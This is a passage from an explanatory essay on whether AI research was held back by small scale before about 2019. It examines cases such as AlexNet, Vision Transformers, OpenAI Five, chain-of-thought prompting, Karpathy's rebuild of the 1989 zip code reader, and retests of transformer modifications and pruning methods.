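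Sevilla and colleagues date the first of these very large runs to late 2015 and estimate that such runs used about a hundred times as much compute as systems on the ordinary trend. They picked out the large systems by eye before finding a numerical threshold that fitted, and say they are not confident in the distinction. Still, the claim that AI research was small before 2019 is clearly truer of universities, and of language models like GPT-2, than of the whole field.

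### Why didn't researchers scale up?

Cost was an obvious obstacle for universities. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes a very long time on a conventional computer that does the multiplications one after another. Graphics chips, developed for video games, do many at once. But researchers were slow to use even the cheap hardware they had. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2005 paper that explained the value of graphics chips for machine learning, and a Stanford group that used them in 2009 to train a network with 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had. MacKenzie dates wider recognition of the chips' value to around 2010.

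The figures in the table also cover only the final training run. Researchers often train a system many times before that to choose settings such as the number of layers. Someone whose runs each take a month can try only a dozen things a year.

Fixed benchmarks gave researchers another reason to run small experiments. A benchmark holds the data constant so that a better score has to come from a better method. Under those rules, a better score from using ten times as much text did not count as an improvement. One 2017 language model in Epoch AI's table is called "GL-LWGC-AWD-MoS-LSTM + dynamic evaluation". Most of the abbreviations stand for techniques that researchers had added, one after another, to raise scores on the same 2 million words of Wikipedia. The model used about as much compute as AlexNet had five years earlier.

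As early as 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft complained that language researchers still compared their methods on a million words or less. They trained four methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". All four were still improving when the training data reached a billion words.

Most researchers also expected large networks to overfit, that is, to memorise the training examples and then do badly on new ones. This was a reasonable fear on the standard datasets. A network the size of AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, has more than 60 parameters for every training word in the Penn Treebank, and would be trained on each word many times. (The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues contains no penalty for size, but it describes models trained on each text about once.) Small datasets therefore made large networks look bad, and people who used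 small networks had less reason to collect more data.

But the fear was exaggerated. At the end of 2018, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that as a model grows, its error on new examples can rise, then fall again once the model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly.

Networks with many layers were also hard to train. To work out how to adjust each parameter, the training program starts from the error in the output and passes a correction signal back through the layers. In many early networks, each layer applied an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 0.25, and the signal was multiplied by that slope at each layer. Ignoring the effect of the parameters, ten layers reduced the signal to at most 0.25^10, or about a millionth, of its original size, so the first layers learned almost nothing.

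Researchers found partial remedies, but in 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft showed that an ordinary network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. They solved the problem by adding shortcuts between layers. A faster computer would not have made the deeper network better, so the researchers who blamed their algorithms were right in this case.

Finally, nobody knew whether the gains from scale would continue. MacKenzie quotes Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared the company's early confidence in continued gains to religious belief. Even GPT-3 did not persuade everyone at first. Gwern Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many people scoffed at training such a large model as a waste, because it brought only moderate gains on benchmarks.

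### Can scale limit a field without anyone noticing?

Karpathy's impression that AI lacked ideas in about 2011 may be an example. In the passage Willison quotes, Karpathy says of a computer ten times as big, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for." After GPT-3, he came to see better algorithms as a bonus, at least for the time being.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and one of AlexNet's designers, gives a similar account. MacKenzie quotes him as saying that other methods used to work slightly better, which was depressing, and that he and his colleagues thought they didn't have quite the right algorithms. By 2019 he had concluded that the problem was mainly a lack of scale.

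Scale can limit a field without its researchers noticing, because they judge what is holding them back partly from their own experiments. If these are all small and use the same data, only a change of method ever improves the results, and it is natural to think that the field lacks better methods. Researchers can't see how much scale matters until someone runs a much larger experiment.

Karpathy may still have been right about the computer he imagined. The largest run of 2011 in Epoch AI's table trained a group of digit-reading networks at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, using 5.2 × 10^16 FLOP on four chips. AlexNet used nine times as much compute a year later, but it also needed ImageNet's labelled photographs and a good method for training a network of that size. GPT-2 used about 37,000 times as much compute as the IDSIA run. A tenfold increase could have seemed nearly useless in 2011 even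 if a 37,000-fold increase, with enough data, would have transformed the field.

Karpathy and Hinton both spoke after scaling had succeeded, which may have affected their memories. But if experts could misjudge the bottleneck then, they can do so now, so some researchers' sense that ideas are scarce today is weak evidence that ideas are the limit.

### Why 2019?

The year 2019 is only a rough dividing line, because evidence that scaling was predictable came earlier. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published measurements of how error falls as training data grows. In translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, error followed a power law over a wide range, which means that it fell by about the same proportion each time the data doubled. Better network designs lowered the error but did not seem to increase that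 proportion.

GPT-2 followed in February 2019, using about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-1 had eight months earlier. It could answer some questions and write rough summaries without being trained for those tasks. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published scaling laws covering parameters, data and compute together, and reported no sign that the trends were ending. Developers could now estimate how much a larger language model would lower the loss before paying for it.

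The 2019 cutoff fits language models best. Very large training runs had begun in 2015 for Go and by 2016 for translation. Some language research stayed small even after GPT-2. In April 2019, for example, Amazon published a Penn Treebank model trained on a single chip with less than a two-thousandth of GPT-2's compute.

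## Which older ideas proved their worth only at larger scale?

The best evidence that AI research used to be too small would be an old method that worked badly for years and then worked well on a bigger computer or dataset, with nothing else changed. No case fits this exactly, because researchers who get better hardware usually improve their methods at the same time, but five come fairly close. In two of them, the method was more than twenty years old when it succeeded. In the other three, it was at most five years old, so those cases are better evidence that scale matters than that small scale had long held back good ideas.

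### Plain networks on a graphics chip

The simplest network with several layers is the multilayer perceptron. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of every unit in the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to it. The weights are the network's parameters. Nothing in this design is specific to images, so the network would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way.

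Researchers train such networks with backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986. The method passes a correction signal back through the layers. The training program uses this signal to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

Plain networks did well on the MNIST digits but never had the best results, and researchers kept making their methods more complicated. In 2003, a plain network with a single hidden layer of 800 units, or about 636,000 parameters, misread 0.70 percent of the test images. A convolutional network had an error rate of 0.40 percent the same year, and by 2006 another had reached 0.39 percent with an extra stage of training that used no labels.

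Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked why nobody had trained a much bigger plain network. One obstacle was time, because training on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks or months. They used a graphics card, the GTX 280, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster. A network with 1.3 million parameters misread 0.49 percent of the digits after 23 hours of training. A network with 12.1 million parameters, trained for 115 hours, misread 0.35 percent, a new record. Extra layers alone did not explain the improvement, since a network with nine hidden layers and 8.9 million parameters misread 0.44 percent, while one with four hidden layers and 6.7 million parameters misread 0.41 percent.

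The record means little, because an error rate of 0.35 percent is 35 mistakes in 10,000 images, against 39 for the previous best method, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The comparison with the plain network of 2003 is much more convincing, because that network made 70 mistakes, twice as many.

The best network would have taken about 190 days to train at a fortieth of the speed. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors were at least another 20 times slower when researchers first tried plain networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. Training would then have taken over ten years.

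Compute was the main difference, but two older techniques also helped. Before each pass through the data, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 digits, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. Without this, a network with 12 million parameters might well have memorised its training set. Patrice Simard and colleagues had published the warping method in 2003, and anyone with a computer could apply it. The other technique was the curved function in each unit, which dates from the 1990s. Its slope reaches 1.14, compared with 0.25 for the usual S-shaped function, so the correction signal faded less.

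Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". One benchmark of tiny grey images can't support so general a claim, and plain networks soon lost their lead. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, combined several plain networks to reach an error rate of 0.31 percent, but the same laboratory then did better with convolutional networks on the same kind of chip.

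### Convolutional networks and ImageNet

Units at different positions in a convolutional network share weights. The network therefore has far fewer parameters than a plain one of similar size, and doesn't have to learn separately what a pen stroke looks like in each corner of the picture.

Convolutional networks worked on digits from the beginning. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) reported that their zip code reader had an error rate of 1 percent when it could decline to classify about 9 percent of the digits. Banks later used this technology to process checks. But convolutional networks did poorly on larger and more complex pictures, and many researchers moved on to support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two categories. In computer vision, support vector machines usually worked from features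 that people had designed by hand.

Fei-Fei Li thought the field needed more data, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on her memoir. She had already built Caltech 101, a dataset of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that vision programs did better when trained on larger and more varied collections. In 2007 she began ImageNet, a dataset meant to cover nearly every kind of object that people recognise. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea way too far. She planned to hire students to label the images, until she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Online workers recruited through Amazon finished the work in two years. ImageNet came out in 2009 with 14 million images, and the conference that accepted Li's paper gave it only a place in a poster session.

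Li then started the annual competition to attract interest. Its usual score is the top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. A support vector machine won in 2010 with an error of 28.2 percent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Another won in 2011 with a barely lower error, and Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet.

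In 2012 AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had also trained on the rest of ImageNet. A single network had an error rate of about 18 percent. AlexNet had just one more layer than LeNet-5, eight instead of seven, but it had 60 million parameters compared with 60,000. It also trained on 20 times as many images, each with about 190 times as many input values.

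AlexNet also had some newer parts, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested separately:

- They replaced the curved function with one that outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive total unchanged. A small test network then reached a given training error six times faster.
- Dropout, a technique from the same laboratory, switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Without it the network overfitted badly.
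- Random crops and mirror images multiplied the number of training pictures by 2,048, though the copies were very similar to one another. Without them, overfitting would have forced the team to use a much smaller network.
- Two smaller changes to the layers lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

Without the faster function, AlexNet would have trained at a sixth of the speed, taking about a month instead of five or six days, and Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks. But a sixfold speedup is tiny compared with the 170,000-fold increase in compute from LeNet-5 to AlexNet. The value of dropout and random crops is harder to estimate because they made up for a lack of data. Without them, even 1.2 million images were too few for a network of this size.

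AlexNet needed both a bigger dataset and faster chips. ImageNet had been available for three years, but the support vector machines trained on it had improved only slightly. With faster chips but a dataset as small as Caltech 101, a network of AlexNet's size would have had more than 6,000 parameters for every image. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further gains simply from waiting for "faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

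The competition's dataset stayed the same size, but the results kept improving. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives winning errors of 6.7 percent in 2014, 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017. So after 2012 the number of images was no longer the main obstacle to a better score. Deeper networks trained with more compute brought the error below a trained person's, which is roughly 5 percent. Better methods would have helped the earliest network too. When Andrej Karpathy retrained the 1989 design in 2022 on the same few thousand digits, modern techniques cut its error by more than half.

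### Transformers for images

By 2020 the transformer had replaced recurrent networks in most language research, but convolutional networks still led in vision. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied an almost unmodified transformer to pictures. Its Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and treats each patch like a word. In every layer, the network scores how relevant each patch is to every other patch and uses the scores to mix information between them.

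A convolutional network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer has almost no such assumptions built in. It even has to learn from the data which patches of an image are next to each other.

The Google researchers trained two sizes of the network on three datasets and tested both on ImageNet. The table shows how often the top prediction was correct.

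| Training set | Images | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet competition set | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| Full ImageNet | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M (Google's own) | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

On the smallest dataset, the larger Vision Transformer did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse than convolutional networks of comparable size. On the largest dataset, the order reversed. To find the crossover, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a small Vision Transformer and ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs similar compute, on random subsets of JFT-300M. The transformer was much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same pattern.

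Compute doesn't explain the reversal. After training on the full JFT-300M, the Vision Transformer that used the least compute (5.5 × 10^19 FLOP) was right 80.7 percent of the time, while ResNet-50 (5.0 × 10^19 FLOP) was right 77.5 percent of the time. So with enough images, the transformer was more accurate even in a run that used about a thirty-fifth of GPT-2's compute. Across all their runs, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that Vision Transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

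*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* also tested a hybrid, in which a convolutional network processed the image before passing it to a transformer. In runs with little compute, the hybrids were slightly better than pure transformers. The advantage disappeared in the largest runs, and at around 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP both kinds scored 87.1 percent. The assumptions built into the convolutional part saved data and compute in small runs but added nothing in large ones, the pattern Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*.

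But the crossover figures come from a single training procedure. The team used the same settings for every subset and added no extra protection against overfitting on the small ones. Two months later, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a Vision Transformer with 86 million parameters on the 1.3 million competition images alone and reached 83.1 percent, mostly by using stronger distortions of the training pictures and better settings. For a network of this size, the better procedure helped nearly as much as training on 230 times as many images. The Vision Transformer's advantage at the largest scale is also unsettled, since in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and matched Vision Transformers that had used similar amounts of compute.

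The delay here was also short. The transformer dates from 2017, when Google was already training on its 300 million images, so Google had both the design and enough data for three years.

### A long game and an existing algorithm

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the part of the map near its units. OpenAI's Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, chose about 20,000 actions per game for each character. It was trained with reinforcement learning, so it had to learn from its rewards which of those actions had helped.

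Learning programs usually give less weight to rewards that arrive later. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number slightly less than 1. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the plans the program can learn, but the harder it is to pick out each action's effect from everything else that happened. OpenAI Five eventually trained with a γ of 0.9997, which halves a reward's weight for about every five minutes of delay. In the 2017 paper that introduced the algorithm it used, the longest such half-life was half a second.

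OpenAI (2018) reported that its researchers, like most of the field, had expected games this long to require fundamentally new methods. The leading candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses a sub-goal and then the actions to reach it. OpenAI instead scaled up an algorithm it already had, Proximal Policy Optimization. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely otherwise, and it limits how much each update can change the program's behaviour. The program learned without records of human games, playing mostly against itself.

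In June 2018 OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota 2 every day on 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores, and beat amateur teams. It lost to professionals that August. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that after further training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions by two games to none in April 2019, and then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. Opponents abandoned nearly half of the games it won. By then it had used about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 35 times as much compute as GPT-2. OpenAI concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

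The algorithm, however, was less than a year old when the project's main training run began. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) points out that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, also did not use hierarchical reinforcement learning, but the paper credits new algorithms of the same general type as the project's, along with large-scale training and self-play.

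People also made the problem easier. The team rewarded OpenAI Five for things like collecting gold and killing opponents, as well as for winning. An earlier one-on-one version learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off at a lower skill when it was rewarded only for wins. Fixed scripts controlled which items the program bought, it could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and it received the state of the game as a list of numbers instead of images of the screen.

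The 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP include a lot of trial and error, because the team repeatedly changed the program and the game rules during ten months of training. A new version trained from scratch with the final code took about a fifth of the compute and won more than 98 percent of its games against the version that had beaten the champions. Training the new version still took about seven times GPT-2's compute, so scale remained necessary after the team had found a good setup.

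Berner and colleagues found that training on each piece of play two or three times halved the speed of learning, and that using it eight times could stop the program from learning to play competently at all. A game can generate unlimited fresh data given enough compute to run it, so compute was what limited the supply. OpenAI noted that experience on this scale can be impractical to collect outside a game or simulation.

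### Chain-of-thought prompting

The last case, chain-of-thought prompting, needed no extra training. A user gives a language model a few example questions with answers that include the intermediate steps, then asks a new question. The model tends to write out its own steps before it answers. Researchers had been training models to write out steps for arithmetic since 2017, but good worked solutions were expensive to collect.

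In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight worked examples and tried them on models of many sizes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The GPT-3 models are later versions that probably had extra training to follow instructions. PaLM and LaMDA are Google models.

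| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, which led them to wrong answers more often than answering directly did. A researcher who had tested the idea only on models with a few billion parameters would have had good reason to drop it.

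Wei and colleagues tested whether the written steps themselves caused the improvement. Writing out steps also let the model do more computation before answering, so the researchers had LaMDA write a row of dots instead of reasoning. It scored 6.4 percent, no better than when it answered directly. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either (6.1 percent).

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters, but its results don't support such a sharp threshold. PaLM's score tripled at 62 billion parameters, a larger gain than LaMDA's at 137 billion. Even the smallest PaLM improved from 55 to 75 percent at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, while large models gained nothing on one-step problems. So the benefit depended on the task and the training as well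 as on size.

Small models trained since then have come close to or beaten much larger ones on math problems. Meta reports that the 1.2-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, gets 44.4 percent on GSM8K with chain of thought, close to the result for GPT-3 with 175 billion. The 3-billion version scores 77.7 percent, well above the largest PaLM. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions written by its much larger model R1. The small model solved 83.9 percent of 500 competition problems, more than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

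These scores don't include a comparison with direct answers, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from writing out steps, but they do show that a small model can write useful steps. Meta trained its small models on up to 9 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as PaLM was trained on, and both companies used the outputs of larger models as training material. The 2022 threshold applied to models trained on the data of that time. Large models were still important to the later success because they supplied part of the better data.

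### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed a more general test in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016). He counted how many years each of six famous results came after its main algorithm and after its main dataset.

| Result | Year | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
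| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies ImageNet pictures | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

On average, the breakthroughs came about 18 years after the algorithms they used were proposed and less than 3 years after the datasets they used became available. Wissner-Gross suggested that data might therefore have been the limit, and that researchers could speed up AI progress by building datasets instead of inventing algorithms.

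The pattern depends heavily on how he chose the dates. He traces each algorithm back to an early ancestor, but often dates the data from its latest version. For example, he counts GoogLeNet's algorithm as 25 years old because convolutional networks existed in 1989, although GoogLeNet also used dropout, from 2012, and a new kind of layer from 2014. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, although Wikipedia, one of the sources, had existed for ten years. If he had dated the algorithms by their newest necessary part, most of the gap might have disappeared.

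Some AI successes depended more on compute than on their datasets. Deep Blue had a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, but its strength came mostly from special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. The Atari "dataset" is a simulator, which produces as much experience as a researcher has the compute to collect.

He also picked only famous successes. A fair test would include datasets that led to no breakthrough and algorithms that worked almost at once. He left out the age of the hardware, too. AlexNet's graphics card went on sale in 2010, a year after ImageNet appeared, so by his reasoning hardware limited AlexNet more than data did. When Cireşan and colleagues set their record, backpropagation had been popular for 24 years and MNIST was 12 years old, but their graphics card was only two years old. OpenAI Five reverses his pattern, because in 2019 the game was six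 years old and the algorithm was two.

Whichever ingredient arrives last will have the shortest delay, so the short delays after new datasets fit the view that data was often the last thing missing, but they can't show that it was the only thing that had been scarce. Wissner-Gross also speculated that, with the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for a machine to write long compositions or pass standardised exams within a few years. The language models that now do both use the transformer, which appeared a year after his essay, and far more compute than anyone used in 2016.

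### Compute, data or both?

Plain neural networks for recognizing digits and OpenAI Five were both limited by compute. A program could make new training examples by warping images of digits or playing more games, so a faster computer also eased the shortage of data.

The Vision Transformer was limited by data. With enough training images, it beat a convolutional network that used similar compute. On a small dataset, making the transformer larger worsened the results. A better training procedure later reduced the number of images it needed.

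Convolutional networks needed both more data and more compute before they could classify ordinary photographs, as AlexNet did. For chain-of-thought prompting, a large enough increase in either one could make up for a lack of the other. Google trained all three sizes of PaLM on the same text, so in 2022 the extra parameters and compute made the method work. Since then, developers have obtained similar or better results from models a hundred times smaller by training them on more and better text.

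## Was scale all that the older methods lacked?

In most of these successes, the computer, the data and the method changed together. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy ran a cleaner test by rebuilding the zip code reader that Bell Laboratories had trained in 1989, then changing it one step at a time. He described the results in a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*, which is the basis of Chameleon's student exercises, *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023).

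### Rebuilding the zip code reader

The network had about 9,760 parameters, and the original took three days to train on a Sun workstation. Karpathy trained his copy on a laptop in about 90 seconds. The original images are probably lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same 16 by 16 pixels and, as in the original, used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing.

| Version | Training images | Test error |
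|---|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Copy with modern methods | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Copy with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| Copy with modern methods and more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Karpathy added the modern methods one after another. A new way of scoring the network's answers let it fit its training digits perfectly but raised the test error slightly, to 4.38 percent. AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, lowered the error to 3.59 percent. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel gave the network more varied examples and lowered the error to 2.19 percent. Finally, dropout and the simple function from AlexNet's units lowered it further.

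Better methods therefore removed about 60 percent of the mistakes without any new data. Bell Labs could have used them, since training would have taken almost twelve days instead of three. But more than half of the improvement came from shifting the images, which creates extra training examples from a small dataset, so the shortage of data still mattered.

With the 1989 methods and seven times as many images, the network made about a third fewer mistakes. Karpathy credits the added data alone, but he also trained for 100 passes instead of 23. The network processed 5 million images instead of about 168,000, which would have kept the 1989 workstation busy for three months. Extra passes over the original images made little difference. So extra compute was worth little by itself, but anyone who wanted to use more data needed more of it. (Using the modern methods and the extra data together saved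 only eight more mistakes than the modern methods alone, a difference that chance could produce.)

Karpathy did not train a larger network, which is what people often mean by scale, though he thought that further gains would probably require one. On the 1989 workstation, a network with ten times as many calculations per image would have taken ten times as long to train, or almost four months with the modern methods. It would also have read each digit more slowly. Based on the number of operations in Karpathy's copy, AlexNet would have taken roughly 60,000 years to train on the same machine. Karpathy concluded that if he travelled back to 1989, he would eventually be stuck without a bigger computer.

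He also had an advantage over the Bell Labs team, because he already knew which methods to try. Someone in 1989 would have had to find them by trial and error, and each trial would have taken several days.

Some modern ideas did not help such a small network. A miniature Vision Transformer did worse than the convolutional network, and replacing the units' curved activation function brought no substantial gain by itself. In networks with more layers, the same replacement could determine whether training worked at all.

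### Why deep networks would not learn

In the vanishing gradient problem, the correction signal, or gradient, fades as it passes back through the layers. Each layer multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on the layer's weights and on the slope of the function in its units. If the factor is 0.5, only about a billionth of the signal is left after thirty layers. If it is 2, the signal grows about a billionfold, and training breaks down as well, so a deep network learns well only if the factor stays close to 1.

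Glorot and Bengio (2010) showed in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that more data does not solve this problem. They wrote a program that could draw an unlimited number of small pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, and trained networks with five hidden layers to name the shapes. There were nine possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong 89 percent of the time. A network with the classic S-shaped function, which runs from 0 to 1, was wrong 83 percent of the time. A similar function that runs from −1 to 1 reduced the error rate to 27 percent, and better starting weights lowered it to 16 percent.

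The classic function did badly because its units saturated, meaning they got stuck on a flat end of the S, where the slope is almost zero and hardly any signal gets through. Glorot and Bengio suggest that this happens because at the start of training, the lower layers turn the picture into something useless for the task. The network makes fewer errors if its output doesn't depend on those layers, so training pushes the units in the last hidden layer towards zero. Zero is at a flat end of a function that runs from 0 to 1, but in the steep middle of one that runs from −1 to 1, where the signal still gets through. A network with five hidden layers never escaped saturation. One with four eventually did, but it ended up with a worse solution than networks that used the other function.

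The usual starting weights were also too small. Researchers drew them at random from a standard range, which cut the variance of the correction signal to a third at every layer. For layers of equal size, Glorot and Bengio's remedy amounts to multiplying the starting weights by √3, or about 1.7.

Glorot and Bengio's calculation treated the function in each unit as a straight line. AlexNet's function, the rectifier, outputs zero for about half of its inputs, which halves the signal's variance at each layer. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) calculated that with Glorot and Bengio's starting weights, the signal shrinks to about 1/2,000 of its intended size over 22 layers and 1/33,000 over 30. In their experiments, the 22-layer network still learned, but the 30-layer network did not, even with more passes through the data. It learned once they made the starting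 weights √2 times as large.

The rectifier dealt with saturation because its slope is 1 for every positive input. Before it became common, many researchers avoided the problem by first training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* found that networks with rectifiers could do without this extra stage if they had enough labelled data. *Successfully and Efficiently Training Deep Multi-layer Perceptrons with Logistic Activation Function* later showed that deep networks could learn even with the older logistic function if their starting weights were drawn around a suitable negative number instead of zero.

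Extra compute could sometimes get around these obstacles. The Oxford team behind VGG16 first trained a shallower network and used its weights to start the deeper ones, which worked but took longer. The proper fixes required almost no extra computation, so in principle someone could have found them in the 1980s. But Glorot and Bengio's experiments were far too large for a 1989 workstation. One run, with 5 million updates of ten pictures each, took roughly 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, about 23,000 times as much as training the zip code reader, by Karpathy's count of its operations.

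The fixes mattered far less on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, with 40,000 training images, the best of Glorot and Bengio's networks had an error rate of 53 percent, compared with 57 percent for the classic one. They suspect that the picture-drawing task showed a bigger difference because it was harder and caused more saturation. Another likely reason is that a network that learns well soon overfits a small dataset. If so, researchers with little data were less likely to notice that their starting weights were wrong.

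Geoffrey Hinton looked back on the early failure of backpropagation in his 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. "We all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed," he wrote, and gave four real reasons:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers chose the starting weights in a stupid way.
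4. They used the wrong type of function in the units.

His numbers are rough but reasonable. The full ImageNet has about 1,900 times as many images as the zip code dataset. AlexNet used about 7 million times as much compute as the 1989 network by Karpathy's count of operations, or about 300,000 times as much using Epoch AI's higher estimate for the 1989 network. The list does not show how much each reason mattered, but a faster computer would have directly fixed only one of them.

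### How many ideas gained nothing from scale?

People remember convolutional networks because they eventually worked. Old ideas that failed on small computers and would also fail on large ones are forgotten, so we can't tell from the famous successes how often scale makes a failed idea work. To find out, someone would have to pick old methods without knowing how they had turned out, and run them all at a larger scale.

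The nearest thing to this is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), which tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in the same program. The researchers trained most versions with about 223 million parameters, or about the same number of operations, on 34 billion tokens. They tested them on language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement, although the original papers had reported gains.

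Most of the changes that helped were either small, such as a different activation function, or added parameters or running time. Several others had been developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. One of the failures, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automated search for better designs.

To check for errors in the retest, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct. The changes could also have failed because each needed its own settings. The researchers tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. This was only one design, so poor settings may explain some of the other failures.

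A test at one size cannot rule out that some of these changes would help in larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 19 mostly newer changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two significantly improved the average score on 12 tests after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of them failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, had raised the average score at the smaller size from 48.3 to 49.2 percent. Nine of the changes completed training at the larger size, and each helped or hurt in the same direction as before. These nine included two clear failures, which still hurt performance, though the larger model had only two and a half times as many parameters.

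Both groups of researchers chose to test ideas that had looked good in small experiments, while the historical argument is mostly about ideas that had looked bad. But the results do show that small experiments can make a useless idea look good or a good idea look useless, as with chain-of-thought prompting.

A large amount of research can settle little, as the work on neural network pruning shows. To prune a network, a researcher trains it, removes the parameters that seem least important, and trains what remains a little more. The idea dates from the late 1980s. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning and found that many methods shrink a network considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. But they could not tell whether the methods had improved in three decades. More than a quarter of the papers did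 not compare their method with any other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and even the most common combination of dataset and design appeared in only 22 papers.

Some of the newer methods repeated older ones. A well-known 2015 paper reintroduced the rule of removing the smallest parameters, which Steven Janowsky had proposed in 1989. This supports the view that many useful ideas are old, but it also means that much faster computers and dozens of papers did not produce a clearly better version of this one. Researchers still published more than 3,000 papers on pruning from 2020 to 2024, according to the updated version of *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023).

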